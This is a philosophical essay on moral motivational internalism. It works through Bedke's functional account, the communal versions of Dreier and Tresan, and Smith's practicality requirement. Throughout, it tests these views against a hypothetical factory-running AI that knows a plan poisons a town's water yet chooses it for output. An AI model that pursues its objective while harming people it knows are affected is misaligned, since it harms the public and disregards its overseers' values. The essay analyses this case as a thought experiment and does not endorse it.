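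The unmoved AI is in the fourth row. Its general motivation is intact, and it pursues output with full vigour. Swartzer points out that depression affects motivation generally, not just moral motivation, so Eve would also struggle to cook dinner or ring a friend. The case of depression, which persuaded many internalists to allow exceptions, is therefore not much like the AI's.

Swartzer also doubts that depression helps externalists as much as they suppose. Many of them conclude from cases like Eve's that moral judgements are never the source of moral motivation and that a separate desire has to supply it. This inference assumes, roughly, that if a person can be in a state without being motivated, that state can't be what motivates people who *are* motivated. But depressed people can also have desires without being motivated to act on them. Swartzer quotes Caitlin Davies, who said of wanting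 to go out and be with her friends, "It doesn't matter how much you want to, you can't." He also describes a father who was heartbroken that he couldn't get out of bed for his son's wedding. A first-person account in the Blog of the APA's *Depression and the Good* (2023) describes lying in bed desperately wanting to get up and feeling as helpless as if handcuffed to the posts.

If the principle were sound, desires couldn't be the source of motivation either, though most externalists think they are. An externalist might answer that the father did have some faint motivation to go, or that he was convinced he would fail if he tried, but an internalist can give the same answer about Eve. If her case is coherent, it supports the more modest claim that a person can make a moral judgement without being moved by it. An internalist can accept that and still hold that moral judgements motivate by themselves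 when nothing interferes.

### The conditional thesis and the dispositional account

Let N(S) mean that S is psychologically normal. Defeasible internalism is then

> □∀S∀φ (J(S, φ) ∧ N(S) → M(S, φ))

According to defeasible internalism, necessarily, anyone who is psychologically normal and judges that she morally ought to φ has some motivation to φ. If someone has no such motivation, then she doesn't make that judgment or she isn't psychologically normal, but we can't infer which from the lack of motivation alone.

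Internalists must explain why normality should make this difference. Simon Blackburn, Gunnar Björnsson and several other non-cognitivists answer that a moral judgement is a desire-like disposition to act, which produces motivation one could notice or act on only in a normally functioning mind. Björnsson's *En internalistisk teori om moraliska uppfattningar* (2000) describes the underlying idea that moral opinions are attitudes and that our motivation to act on them comes at least partly from the opinions themselves. On this view, Eve's judgement is still the same disposition, but her depression prevents it from having its usual effect.

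This lets non-cognitivists keep the claim that moral judgements are desire-like while admitting that they sometimes fail to motivate the person who makes them. It also fits what we say about other desires. Yu argues in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* that depressed people plausibly keep desires which their depression masks, even when they feel nothing.

But "motivation" is somewhat ambiguous in the thesis. Caj Strandberg, in *Expressivism and Dispositional Desires* (2012), points out that internalist claims vary depending on whether judgement and motivation are dispositional (standing tendencies) or occurrent (states at work now). If motivation is a mere tendency to act, then Eve has it, since a masked tendency is still a tendency, and her case does not refute strong internalism. The condition about normality is needed only if M(S, φ) means motivation that is actually at work. Some of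 the disagreement between Eggers and his opponents may be about which meaning to use.

A more serious difficulty is that some unmoved judges seem to have no masked disposition. Faraci and McPherson see no clear reason why every such judge should have one. Blackburn himself, in a passage that Bedke quotes, allows for a psychology like Satan's, in which knowing that something is evil can be a reason to do it. In the factory, Satan would be an AI with *w* = −20, which scores plan A at 119.8 because it is wrong. He isn't listless, and it is hard to see why goodness should emerge if we removed whatever was interfering with him.

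The AI with *w* = 0 fails the same test. Its drive is intact, it has no suppressed concern for the town, and only giving it a new weight would make it choose plan B. On the dispositional account, its confidence isn't a moral judgement, because the AI lacks the disposition that such a judgement requires.

### Bedke's functional account

Bedke ties moral judgement to what it is for, rather than to a disposition in the individual. He borrows the idea of a proper function from Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology and language. Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that caused them to multiply. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. A diseased heart that pumps nothing still has that function, so it is still a heart, though a bad one. A mechanical pump may move blood well, but it isn't a heart because it lacks that history.

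He then argues that moral practices have a history of the same sort. Habits such as keeping promises and helping others can spread when people who have them deal mostly with one another, because they gain from cooperation without meeting too many cheats. Such habits need something in the mind that turns "I ought to help" into helping. Judgements that did this would have done better than judgements that merely recognised an obligation. So one function of a person's judgement that she ought to φ is to motivate her to φ, and this contributes to the function of moral practices much as a ventricle's function contributes to the heart's.

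Bedke's thesis is that a moral judgement necessarily has this purpose, not that it necessarily motivates, so a single unmoved judge can't refute it. He adds that the judgement must belong to a social practice whose purpose is partly to get people to do typically moral things. Eve's judgement has its purpose but fails to fulfil it, like a spark plug that doesn't fire. Bedke thinks his view has an advantage over externalism because he can call the *judgement* defective, whereas externalists can only find fault with the person. John Mumm, in an essay that Sharadin reviews, reaches a similar compromise with a different function. He thinks moral judgements serve to coordinate people's conduct by expressing attitudes such as blame and guilt, and that an amoralist's judgements are real but second-class because they don't do this.

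A state that is plainly a moral judgement but has no such purpose could refute Bedke's view. He considers a community exactly like ours that popped into existence during a lightning storm in a swamp. Its members talk about right and wrong and act accordingly, but they have no evolutionary history, so nothing in them has a proper function. Many people would say that they make moral judgements. Bedke suggests that this intuition may weaken as we learn more about how morality evolved, just as the discovery that water is H₂O may have narrowed what we are willing to call water. His fallback is to count a state as a moral judgement if it is similar enough to actual moral judgements.

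### What is normal for a machine?

If defeasible internalism is true, the AI with *w* = 0 either doesn't judge that plan A is wrong or isn't normal. Faraci and McPherson stress that normality here isn't statistical, so we can't determine whether the AI is normal by counting how many AIs behave like it. We need another standard of normality, and there are at least three candidates.

**The human standard.** Internalists took their idea of a normal mind from people. If being normal means having roughly the psychology of a healthy adult, the factory AI is abnormal, and perhaps every other AI will be too. The thesis then doesn't apply to it. Its 99% may be a moral judgement that has no effect on what it does, and a defeasible internalist can accept that an AI knows right from wrong and doesn't care. But she also has no reason to expect that a better AI *will* care. The AI with *w* = 20 is just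 as unlike a human being, so internalism doesn't explain its good behaviour.

The human standard can also be read as a list of disorders, such as depression, exhaustion and emotional disturbance. The AI in question has none of these, so on that reading it counts as normal and the thesis applies to it. Because it doesn't care about right and wrong, its confidence about them isn't moral judgement. A defender of the human standard therefore has to decide whether a mind very different from ours is abnormal even if it has no disorder. The literature on depression gives little help with this, because its cases are all human.

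If we measure an AI by the standard of its own kind, one whose makers gave it *w* = 0, and which runs as they intended, is normal, just as a dog that can't read is a normal dog. The philosopher Jamie Dreier, in a remark that Bedke quotes, says similarly that behaviour flowing from a person's lifelong state of character "is normal for her". The thesis then applies to the AI, which must be moved if it is judging, and since it isn't moved, it isn't judging.

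This verdict depends on the AI's past, which may seem strange. Suppose a second AI was built with *w* = 20, and a memory fault later set *w* to 0. It is now abnormal for its kind, so the thesis allows that it judges plan A to be wrong. The second AI may therefore know that it is doing wrong, while the first can't, even though both have the same confidence, give the same answers and poison the same town.

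It is also unclear which kind an AI belongs to. The first machine is a normal specimen of its own model. But if its kind is "systems that learned moral language from people", and most of those are meant to act on what they learned, it looks defective. A dog belongs to a species whether or not anyone has classified it, but we can define an AI's kind narrowly or broadly, and whether the machine counts as defective depends on which definition we choose.

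**The standard of function.** This standard concerns what the AI's moral confidence is for. Bedke wrote about evolution, but he allows that design can also give things a purpose. Training also somewhat resembles selection, since it preserves and strengthens whatever in a network improves the results. However, Bedke's model needs a varied population whose members make copies at different rates, while training usually adjusts a single network. We can grant that the purpose of a state in a trained AI is whatever effect led the training to keep it.

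Suppose the makers rewarded the AI only for predicting what people say about right and wrong. Its state of confidence then exists because it got those predictions right, so its function is to predict. The state is working perfectly when it stands at 99% and has no influence on the AI's plan. It isn't a broken moral judgement, because influencing the plan was never its function.

Now suppose that training kept the state because it steered earlier versions of the AI away from harmful plans, and that someone later set *w* to 0 to raise output. The confidence is still supposed to guide what the AI does, but it no longer does so. On Bedke's account, it can be a genuine moral judgement that is malfunctioning. So the AI can know that it is wrong to be poisoning the town and still be unmoved.

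Language models fall somewhere between these two, because their makers generally train them first to predict text and later to prefer some answers and actions to others. A state may start out as a predictor and end up guiding conduct. Bedke distinguishes what a thing is for from what it happens to do. Goose liver is used in pâté, for example, but that isn't the liver's purpose. Similarly, if engineers merely attach a filter that reads the model's moral predictions and blocks some of its actions, guiding action isn't the predictions' purpose. If further training then preserves those states *because* they guide action, they plausibly acquire that purpose.

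On Bedke's account, the purpose of a moral judgement is to motivate the one who makes it. An AI that a company trained to give moral advice has states whose purpose is to influence the company's customers instead. It could be an excellent adviser, with every part working as intended, without making any first-person moral judgements that it could ignore.

| What "normal" means | The AI with *w* = 0 | Can its 99% be a moral judgement? |
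|---|---|---|
| Like a healthy human being | Abnormal | Yes, the thesis doesn't apply |
| Free of human disorders | Normal | No |
| As its own kind should be | Normal if built that way | No |
| | Abnormal if a fault caused it | Yes |
| Doing what training selected it for | Normal if selected to predict moral talk | No |
| | Malfunctioning if selected to guide its own conduct | Yes, a broken one |

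"Yes" in the last column means only that a defeasible internalist can allow it. The state would still have to meet the other requirements for a judgement, such as being about wrongness and not just the number of people who fall ill.

The standard of function seems the best of the three. It explains why Eve and a faulty machine belong together, and it turns the argument about which group the AI belongs to into a question about its training, which its makers may be able to answer. But it too has an odd result. An AI that got *w* = 20 by pure accident, like the people from the swamp, would make no moral judgements, even though it would protect the town every time. Bedke's fallback would avoid this, but it depends entirely on which similarities count, and an AI is similar to us in some respects and very different in others.

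None of these verdicts shows how to make the AI act better. Bedke says explicitly that this kind of biological purpose isn't a reason to act. The purpose of a car's ignition is to start the engine, but that gives nobody a reason to start it. An AI that learned its moral judgements were supposed to motivate it could accept this and carry on as before.

### Is the condition empty?

Björklund and colleagues cite several philosophers who worry that a condition like "normal" could make internalism vacuous. Suppose Eve counts as abnormal because her moral judgements don't motivate her. The thesis then says that whoever judges that she ought to φ is motivated to φ, unless her judgement doesn't motivate her, which every externalist believes. In the same way, it is necessarily true that whoever believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, unless she is in a condition in which the belief doesn't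 make her take one.

To avoid this, internalists need a test for normality that doesn't mention moral motivation. One such test is whether a person can do the other things she wants to do. Eve can't, so she counts as abnormal. But Svavarsdóttir's Patrick shows no sign of such trouble. He agrees that he ought to help a persecuted stranger but can't be bothered. Nick Zangwill thinks people are often indifferent to moral demands they sincerely accept, and his example, as Sharadin reports it, is the mercenary. If he is right, this indifference is too common to be a disorder.

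If Patrick is normal, the thesis implies that he doesn't really judge, which is the problem strong internalism had. If he is abnormal *because* he is unmoved, the thesis is empty again. So the exceptions help with depression but not with the healthy amoralist, and the unmoved AI is much more like the healthy amoralist. Kate Manne's version has a related problem. She replaces normality with the condition that the agent takes towards herself the practical stance "which is fitting for such judgments", and we need to be able to say what that stance is without mentioning that it motivates.

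Blackburn replies that externalists can "win individual battles" but internalists win the war, because we understand the unmoved judge only against a background in which judgements do motivate. Similarly, a joint can be out only if there is a position in which it would be in. This gives "normal" some content, since it rules out a world where moral judgements never had any connection to motivation, but it is less clear that it gives enough. Externalists also think there is a background of people who act on their moral judgements, and they explain it by those people's sympathy and wish to be good. To disagree with them, internalists have to show that the background is necessary for moral judgement and not just very common.

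Bedke's account is less vulnerable to the charge of emptiness. "Hearts pump blood when they work properly" isn't a tautology, because we can find out what hearts are for without assuming that they pump blood, and it could have turned out that they don't. Similarly, the history of moral judgement could turn out to have nothing to do with motivating the person who judges. But an externalist can accept most of the account. She can agree that moral judgements evolved to motivate and that Patrick's are in this sense defective, while denying that a state *must* have this history to be a moral judgement. Bedke admits that his explanation of what goes wrong in amoralists doesn't rely on this claim about necessity, but without it he is no longer defending internalism.

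The charge is harder to answer for machines. Doctors could recognise depression in people long before any philosopher needed it for an argument about moral judgement. AI systems have no comparable standard of health, except whether they do what their makers intended. By that standard, an AI whose makers intended *w* = 0 is not abnormal.

Bedke notices another ambiguity in what Blackburn, Dreier and Mark Timmons say about the normal case. "Normal" could mean normal for the individual, so that a state counts as a moral judgement only if states of that type usually move the person who has it. That would rule out a lifelong amoralist, and Bedke thinks such a person is possible. He therefore prefers to define normality by the community, so that such an amoralist can make genuine moral judgements provided that the people around him are usually moved by theirs.

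## Versions satisfied by the motivation of others

Bedke's appeal to the community suggests another way to weaken internalism. Instead of excusing judges who are unwell, we can allow the motivation to be somewhere else. On community-based internalism, a judgement can count as moral without moving the judge, provided that related judgements do motivate, whether these are her own earlier ones or those of her community. As a formula,

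> □∀S∀φ (J(S, φ) → M(S, φ) ∨ R(S, φ))

Here R(S, φ) means that some moral judgements suitably connected with S's judgement come with motivation. Björklund and colleagues call this deferred internalism. Its defenders disagree about which connections are suitable.

### Losing one's concern and never having had it

Björklund and colleagues compare two people who say that a life of service is good. The first used to live by this view but no longer cares about anyone but herself. It still makes sense to say that she thinks a life of service is good, because she has lost her motivation without changing her mind. The second has never cared about anyone but herself. It is much less natural to say that she holds this view, and we may suspect that she is repeating something she has heard.

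Simon Blackburn discusses Milton's Satan, who once served heaven and now appears committed to evil. He warns against assuming that such a figure has no moral attitudes left. Othello still loves Desdemona as he smothers her, so an attitude can survive in someone who acts against it. If an agent really is completely unconcerned about duty, Blackburn requires a background of either motivation by duty or a society that insists on duty.

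It isn't obvious how this fits with Blackburn's non-cognitivism. If a moral judgement is a desire-like state, it is hard to see how someone could still have it after the desire has gone, or how other people's desires could supply it. (In a passage that Tresan (2008), in *Metaethical Internalism*, quotes, Blackburn says that we begin to talk of "mere lip-service" when an agent is completely cold, which suggests that he wouldn't count that agent as a judge.)

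The life-of-service example also supports the community version less than it may seem to. The woman who never cared presumably grew up among people who did. If their motivation is enough, she does judge that a life of service is good, and we are wrong to be reluctant to say so. So the example favours a version based on the individual's own past.

### A planet of moral scientists

Lenman provides a better case for the community version. He imagines a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are much better than we are at discovering moral facts. Their universities have morality departments where "moral scientists" record these facts, much as astrophysicists record theirs, but nobody ever acts on them. Lenman finds the story preposterous, which he thinks it shouldn't be if externalism is true.

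His explanation relies on Hare's suggestion that an amoralist uses "good" to mean what other people call good. This works for one person, whose use of the word is parasitic on everyone else's, but on the planet Amorality, where everyone would use it this way, "the parasite has no host". Each inhabitant would mean what the others think that the others think is good, and so on without end.

Brink might reply that the planet seems absurd only because human nature makes us care about what is in fact good. Lenman answers that a single amoralist would then seem absurd for the same reason, and the single amoralist was supposed to be the externalist's best case. Brink's explanation also doesn't apply to machines, so an externalist who relies on it has no reason to find a planet of unmoved AIs absurd.

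Lenman doesn't accept community-based internalism. He thinks that even an amoralist surrounded by moral people only reports what they call good. Dreier and Tresan agree with him that a whole community of amoralists is impossible, but they allow that a single amoralist may make real moral judgments.

### Dreier's speaker relativism

Jamie Dreier holds that someone can make a moral judgement without being moved by it only if they were morally motivated in the past or take part in a practice where moral judgements often motivate. In *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), he argues that the best explanation of internalism is a form of relativism. On this view "right" works somewhat like "that", except that its meaning depends on the speaker's attitudes rather than on what the speaker is pointing at. If Mary approves of maximising happiness, she uses "right" to refer to maximising happiness,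 while Ruttiger, who approves of treating people as ends, uses it to refer to treating people as ends. A speaker with no such attitude expresses no belief by calling something right, just as "that is heavy" expresses none if nothing settles what "that" is.

Dreier allows for speakers who are unmoved by their moral judgments by letting a speaker's former attitudes, or those of people suitably connected with her, fix what she means. For the AI that runs the factories, *w*, the weight of its moral verdicts in its choices, is zero. If *w* has always been zero and the AI has no other moral attitudes, its word "wrong" must get its meaning from people's attitudes. But Mary's and Ruttiger's attitudes would give the word different meanings, and the AI may have read both of them. Dreier needs a further rule to determine whose attitudes count.

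Dreier's main thought experiment describes a community of "Sadists". They apply a word to helping, honesty and fidelity, just as we apply "right", but they are repelled by whatever they apply it to. Dreier thinks they clearly don't believe that helping is right. Tresan points out that, strictly, this shows only that believing an act right excludes being repelled by it. The Sadists correspond to a society of AIs with *w* = −20. We need a separate judgement about a society with *w* = 0, whose members are merely indifferent.

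### Tresan's planets and banknotes

Tresan wants to explain the same intuitions without relativism. He begins with two sentences that are easy to confuse:

- Necessarily, parents have children.
- Parents necessarily have children.

Necessarily, parents have children, because nobody counts as a parent without a child. It doesn't follow that the people who are in fact parents could not have remained childless. Tresan thinks that philosophers make the same mistake about moral judgement when they start from "necessarily, moral beliefs come with motivation" and conclude that moral beliefs have a special nature which guarantees motivation.

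His analogy with planets, which Björklund and colleagues report, separates the two claims. A planet must orbit a star to count as one, but if a passing star pulled it away, the same ball of rock would drift on through space without being a planet. (Astronomers do talk about "rogue planets", which spoils the example slightly but not the point.)

A moral judgement can be an ordinary belief, just as an inspiring belief can. Suppose that Joe is glad to get up every morning because he believes that God loves him. His belief is inspiring, and it is necessarily true that inspiring beliefs inspire. Yet Joe could have had the same belief and stayed in bed, and then it would not have been inspiring. Similarly, Tresan suggests that we call certain beliefs moral because of their role in guiding action. They may still need a separate desire to produce action, as the Humean theory of motivation requires.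 So our reluctance to credit a community of amoralists with moral beliefs doesn't show that moral beliefs are partly desires.

On some versions of internalism, a moral belief needn't motivate everyone who holds it. Similarly, banknotes are money only if people generally buy and sell with them, but a shopkeeper can frame one and never spend it. In the communal version that Tresan defends in *The Challenge of Communal Internalism* (2009), a belief with a certain content counts as moral only if beliefs with that content come with motivation in the believer's community. This is a weak requirement. Even Philippa Foot, whom Lenman describes as a prominent externalist, held that people in general use moral terms to teach particular kinds of conduct, though this doesn't imply that any individual speaker must feel or do anything in particular.

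The view implies that moral beliefs are only contingently moral, so the same belief you have about promises could have existed without being a moral belief. Tresan accepts this and compares the belief to a car. The car in your driveway also seems to be something that has to be a car, he says, but the same object could have formed by coincidence in a world without minds, where nothing would have made it a car.

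### Can we do without the background?

Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele replied to Lenman in 2005, and Svavarsdóttir has made a similar point. As Björklund and colleagues summarise, these externalists insist that we can imagine amoralists without assuming a background of people who are moved by their moral judgements. Bedke answers that externalists find such amoralists conceivable only because they still tacitly assume that background.

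Bedke may be right, but this is hard to test because everyone who tries the thought experiment comes from a community where moral judgements motivate, and nobody's intuitions are free of that influence. Externalists can also explain away the opposite intuition. Svavarsdóttir suggests that amoralists puzzle us because we expect anyone who bothers to make moral judgements to have some moral commitment. If we learn of another reason for making them, the puzzlement should disappear.

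AIs are a good test of her suggestion, because they can have such a reason. Imagine an isolated society of AIs that have never met a human or read anything a human wrote. They get points for sorting acts into two classes, which they label "right" and "wrong", and their classes match ours. They never act on the labels. The points explain why they bother with the sorting, but it remains unclear whether "wrong" means wrong in their language. Svavarsdóttir's explanation therefore seems to account for only part of the puzzlement.

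(It also matters who chose the rule for awarding points. If a programmer picked it because she thinks those acts are wrong, a person who cares has come back into the story, much as Bedke suspects. To keep the society isolated, we have to suppose that the match with our classes is a coincidence.)

Lenman imagines scientists on a planet where nobody eats, who study a property they find intellectually interesting. It turns out to belong to exactly the things we find delicious, and chefs on Earth get excited about the results. But the scientists haven't been investigating deliciousness, a concept they don't have. In the same way, we could use the AIs' lists as a moral guide without supposing that the AIs made moral judgements.

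### The trained AI and the isolated society

We can compare this society with a single AI that learned its moral words from human writing and has never been moved by a moral verdict. The table covers this AI and two variations, and shows whether each version *allows* the AI's verdict to be a moral judgement, on the assumption, for now, that an AI trained on human writing belongs to the human community.

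| | Own motivation, now or earlier | Own or the community's (Dreier) | The community's (Tresan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from human writing, *w* always 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned from human writing, *w* once 20 and now 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any member of the isolated society, *w* always 0 | No | No | No |
| A lone AI with *w* = 20 in that society | Yes | Yes | No |

On a version that requires the individual's own motivation, neither the trained AI nor the isolated society can know right from wrong, because neither has ever cared. The communal versions rule out only the isolated society, so they allow the trained AI to know right from wrong without caring. Their defenders therefore do not disagree with an externalist about any single AI that belongs to our community.

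The last row depends on a reading of Tresan that Björklund and colleagues mention as a possibility, on which an individual's own motivation isn't enough if her community lacks it. This reading has the strange result that an AI with indifferent neighbours makes no moral judgement, even if it always spares the town because it classes poisoning as "wrong". It also implies that nobody could have been the first to make a moral judgement, because moral motivation would have had to spread before there were any moral judgements. Dreier's either/or condition avoids both results.

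We can also infer little about what the isolated society's members can know from the fact that it is excluded. On Tresan's view, their beliefs might have the same content as ours and be just as true. They could know that poisoning the water has whatever property wrongness is, and their belief would lack only the role that makes it a moral one. Lenman's comparison with deliciousness goes further, because it suggests that they lack the concept altogether.

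### Does an AI trained on human text belong to the community?

The case for saying yes starts from the way we borrow words from other people. Hilary Putnam gives the example of a man who can't tell an elm from a beech but can still think about elms, because he got the word from a community in which some people can tell them apart. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, considers the debate about what our thoughts represent alongside the debate about moral motivation. If an AI can borrow the meaning of "wrong" in the same way, its beliefs about wrongness may have the same content as those of people who care.

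But sharing the content of a community's moral judgments doesn't make someone a member of that community. A historian can learn the taboos of a vanished religion from the writings of people who dreaded breaking them. She understands the words and can apply them correctly to new cases, but she is reporting what those people would have thought forbidden. An AI trained only to predict what people write looks more like this historian than like a member of the community.

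The AI's ability to disagree with everybody doesn't settle the matter. Lenman notes that an atheist may think he interprets Scripture better than believers do, and an amoralist may likewise think she applies a society's moral code better than the people who accept it. An AI that calls some popular practice wrong might be applying our code in the same way. Lenman admits that this explanation works only if the disagreements are fairly minor. If the AI disagreed with us about nearly everything, it could not plausibly be interpreting our code, and we'd have to ask what it was talking about.

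Tresan's banknote suggests a better test. The framed note is still money because it came out of the practice of buying and selling and could go back into it. A photograph of a banknote isn't money, however exact it is. An AI's verdicts are more like the framed note if people consult them, argue with them, correct them and sometimes act on them, and more like the photograph if the AI only predicts sentences in a laboratory and nobody uses its answers. By this test, an AI that advises people about moral questions has a reasonable claim to belong to the practice of moral judgment, but training on human text isn't enough by itself.

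That leaves Dreier's requirement that judgements in the practice *often* motivate. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, who are always somewhat moved by their moral judgements, and 99,000 AIs, which never are. If each makes one moral judgement a day, only 1% of the town's judgements motivate. It would be absurd to conclude that the people had stopped making moral judgements, so a simple count can't be the right measure. Defenders of a communal version have to say that the people's judgements are central to the practice and that the AIs' judgements depend on them. If the people then stopped caring about right and wrong, and the community's past didn't count, the AIs would stop making moral judgements too, although nothing inside them had changed.

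## Versions that bind only the practically rational

Community-based internalism lets other people supply the motivation. Rationality-conditional internalism requires it of the judge herself, but only if she is practically rational. Michael Smith gave this version its best-known form in *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to his "practicality requirement", anyone who judges that it is right for her to φ has some motivation to φ, or else she is practically irrational. (By "right" he meant required. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, says he has since been persuaded that the word is better understood as "permissible".) If P(S) means that S is practically rational, the thesis is

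> □∀S∀φ (J(S, φ) ∧ P(S) → M(S, φ))

Rationality-conditional internalism is defeasible internalism with a condition of rationality instead of normality, and the two versions exempt many of the same people from the claim that moral judgement motivates. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg, 2024) lists weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion as the failings that Smith counts as irrational. But Smith also gives an argument for the link between judgement and motivation, based on what a moral judgement is about.

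### Smith's derivation

In Strandberg's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If it is right for someone to φ, she has a normative reason to φ, meaning a consideration that justifies φ-ing. This is moral rationalism, which Smith takes to be a conceptual truth. So if she judges that it is right to φ, she believes that she has a reason to.
2. What she has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. So she believes that her fully rational self would want her to φ.
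3. If she believes this and has no desire to φ, her attitudes don't fit together.
4. That lack of fit is a kind of practical irrationality. So if she is practically rational, she has some desire to φ.

Full rationality is very demanding here. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagines her options properly, and has a coherent and unified set of desires.

Step 3 is easiest to see in a non-moral case. A man might believe that he would want himself to see a dentist if he had all the facts and had thought clearly, yet have no desire to go. Something is wrong with him by his own standards, and Smith thinks the same thing is wrong with someone who is unmoved by her moral judgement. If two people share a belief about what they would want if fully rational, but only one has the matching desire, Smith says the one with the desire is more coherent, even if the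 belief is false.

The fully rational self is an adviser rather than a model to copy. In Smith's example, you have lost a humiliating game of squash and want to smash your opponent in the face with your racket. Your fully rational self would walk over and shake hands, but would want *you* to leave the court.

If the derivation succeeds, it answers the Humean argument for non-cognitivism. Moral judgements can be beliefs, and beliefs can be unable to motivate without a desire, because a coherent person who makes the judgement will also have the desire. Strandberg notes that Tresan's simpler solution, on which we call a belief moral only if motivation accompanies it, fits Smith's thesis poorly. If this were just a matter of labelling, it would be odd for the label to depend on whether the believer was rational. Smith explains the rationality condition by the belief's content.

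Smith's main argument against externalism is different, and Björklund and colleagues call it the "fetishist argument". Suppose a good woman becomes convinced that she ought to stop eating meat, and her motivation changes to match. Smith thinks that externalists must explain this change by a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He considers this desire a fetish, because good people care directly about what makes an act right, such as its effect on someone's well-being. The factory AI with *w* = 20 is a pure case of Smith's fetishist. Its formula contains only its confidence that a plan is wrong, with no term for the town or the water. Its makers might want an AI that follows its moral verdicts, whatever they are, but if it mistakenly became convinced that sparing the town was wrong, it would act against the town just as readily. Björklund and colleagues observe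 that, after many replies to Smith, this argument remains as contentious as the intuitions about amoralists.

### Korsgaard on reasons and Wedgwood on "ought"

Christine Korsgaard made rationality the condition before Smith did. In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), she argued that claims about practical reasons must be capable of motivating *rational* persons. Her requirement applies to reasons, whereas Smith's applies to people who make judgements. She rejected the inference from "this consideration doesn't move her" to "she has no reason to act on it". A reason is still a reason for someone even when rage, grief or illness stops it from moving her.

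Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* how Korsgaard used this point against Hume. If a man doesn't take an obvious means to his end, Hume has to say that the man doesn't really want the end or wants something else more. Korsgaard thought that the man might instead be failing to respond to a reason he recognises, which she called "true irrationality". She even imagined a being that could work out the means to its ends and not be moved by the result.

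The factory AI isn't that being, since it works out which plan makes the most units and carries it out. If it is irrational, it must be responding wrongly to moral reasons, and we can't determine from Korsgaard's requirement whether it has any. A follower of Hume can accept the requirement and still maintain that an AI that wants only output has reasons only to increase output. Wahrenberger similarly complains in *Reason and Practical-Regret* that the requirement is trivial because it rules out no theory of practical reason.

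Russell objects that Korsgaard can explain why a reason fails to move someone, by citing grief or rage, but not how a reason succeeds. She thinks the person's rationality is enough to explain success, just as we need no special mechanism to explain why a rational person believes the conclusion of a sound argument. But actions, unlike beliefs, involve changing something in the world, and Russell wants to know how reason alone could do that. In his analogy, dampness may explain why a flame fails to light something flammable, but it wouldn't explain why dry things burn.

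In a machine this is an engineering problem. Some working connection has to link the AI's judgment that it has a reason to its choice of a plan, and *w* represents that connection in the example. We can choose to call the AI rational only if *w* is above zero, but doing so doesn't raise *w*.

Ralph Wedgwood's version, from *The Nature of Normativity* (2007), is that necessarily, if someone is rational and judges that she ought, all things considered, to φ, she intends to φ. This requires more than Smith's version, since intending is more than having some desire. But it doesn't require a person to intend an act she thinks morally required if she also thinks that, all things considered, she ought to do something else. Two AIs that both choose plan A, which poisons the town's water, illustrate the difference between the versions.

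| The AI that chooses plan A | By Smith's requirement | By Wedgwood's |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.01, judges that morally and all things considered it ought to choose plan B | Not convicted | Irrational |
| *w* = 0, judges that morally it ought to choose plan B but all things considered plan A | Irrational | Not convicted |

The first AI satisfies Smith's requirement because a trace of motivation is enough. The second AI does exactly what it thinks it ought to do overall, so it satisfies Wedgwood's version. To show that the second AI violates his requirement, Wedgwood would need the further claim that moral requirements settle what one ought to do overall, and many people who aren't amoralists doubt that.

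### The rational amoralist

Externalists attack Smith's first step with the rational amoralist, who sees what morality requires but denies that she has any reason to comply. Philippa Foot's comparison with etiquette makes her easier to imagine. Etiquette may require us to answer an invitation in the third person, and someone can know this while seeing no reason to do it. The rational amoralist thinks of morality in the same way. Her attitudes fit together because she doesn't believe that her fully rational self would want her to do what is right. The factory AI could likewise report that plan A is wrong and that it has no reason to avoid plan A, without the conflict in attitudes that the coherence argument relies on.

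Smith can reply that the amoralist hasn't mastered the concept of rightness, since anyone who has mastered it knows that what is right is what we have reason to do. But this reply has the same problem that strong internalism had with Patrick. The only evidence that the amoralist lacks the concept is that she denies a philosophical thesis many philosophers also deny.

In 1994 Smith thought that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently from him were mistaken about their own concepts. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he no longer thinks he needs to accuse them of that mistake, and he allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. If some people's concept of rightness implies nothing about reasons, the derivation doesn't apply to their judgements. An AI that learned its moral words from many people's writing could have picked up either concept.

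Moral rationalists can also accept that the rational amoralist is possible. Mark van Roojen's *Moral rationalism and rational amoralism* (2010) is named after this problem, and Björklund and colleagues list him among those who make practical rationality the condition. A rationalist can distinguish what is true of rightness from what a competent judge has to believe about it. Suppose that a nurse wants to give her patient paracetamol and has a bottle labelled "acetaminophen". If she doesn't know that these are two names for the same drug, she isn't irrational to leave the bottle alone. Similarly, moral requirements might be requirements of reason, and an amoralist who hadn't realised this could be unmoved without being irrational.

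This saves moral rationalism but violates the practicality requirement, because the amoralist now makes a moral judgment, is rational and is still unmoved. The requirement has to be restricted to people who also accept that moral requirements give them reasons. An AI unmoved by its moral judgments could then avoid counting as irrational because it held a mistaken view about metaethics.

### From belief to desire

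Even someone who accepts moral rationalism may doubt the rest of the derivation. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, denies that what we have reason to do is what we would want if we were fully rational, and also thinks that Smith's defence of the practicality requirement fails. Strandberg objects that "rational" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2, an agent is rational if she is fully informed and her desires cohere with each other, but in steps 3 and 4 she is rational if she desires what she believes she would desire in that state.

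An AI can satisfy one of these standards by violating the other. Suppose the factory AI wants only output, and would still want only output if it were fully rational, but wrongly believes that its fully rational self would want plan B. If it acquires a desire to choose plan B, its desires match its belief better but are further from what it would want if it were fully rational. Strandberg adds that someone whose desires match her belief may still be depressed or weak-willed. So the kind of rationality that the coherence argument supports isn't obviously the kind that was supposed to explain depression and weakness of will. He also questions whether a belief can cohere with a desire at all, given that beliefs have to fit the world and desires are meant to change it.

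Smith's defenders could settle for the second standard and give up the claim that all the failings on his list are of one kind. The man who thinks he would want to see a dentist does seem incoherent, whatever we say about depression. But a person can be wrong about her own desires. If the AI believes that its *w* is 20 when it is 0, it thinks it has the desire that its belief requires. An outside observer could see the mismatch, but the AI would see nothing to correct.

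A further problem is that an AI could become coherent without becoming moral. Smith (2023) describes the requirement as "wide-scope", which means that rationality requires you not to believe that you have the reason while lacking the desire. An AI can satisfy this requirement either by raising *w* or by ceasing to believe that it has any reason to spare the town.

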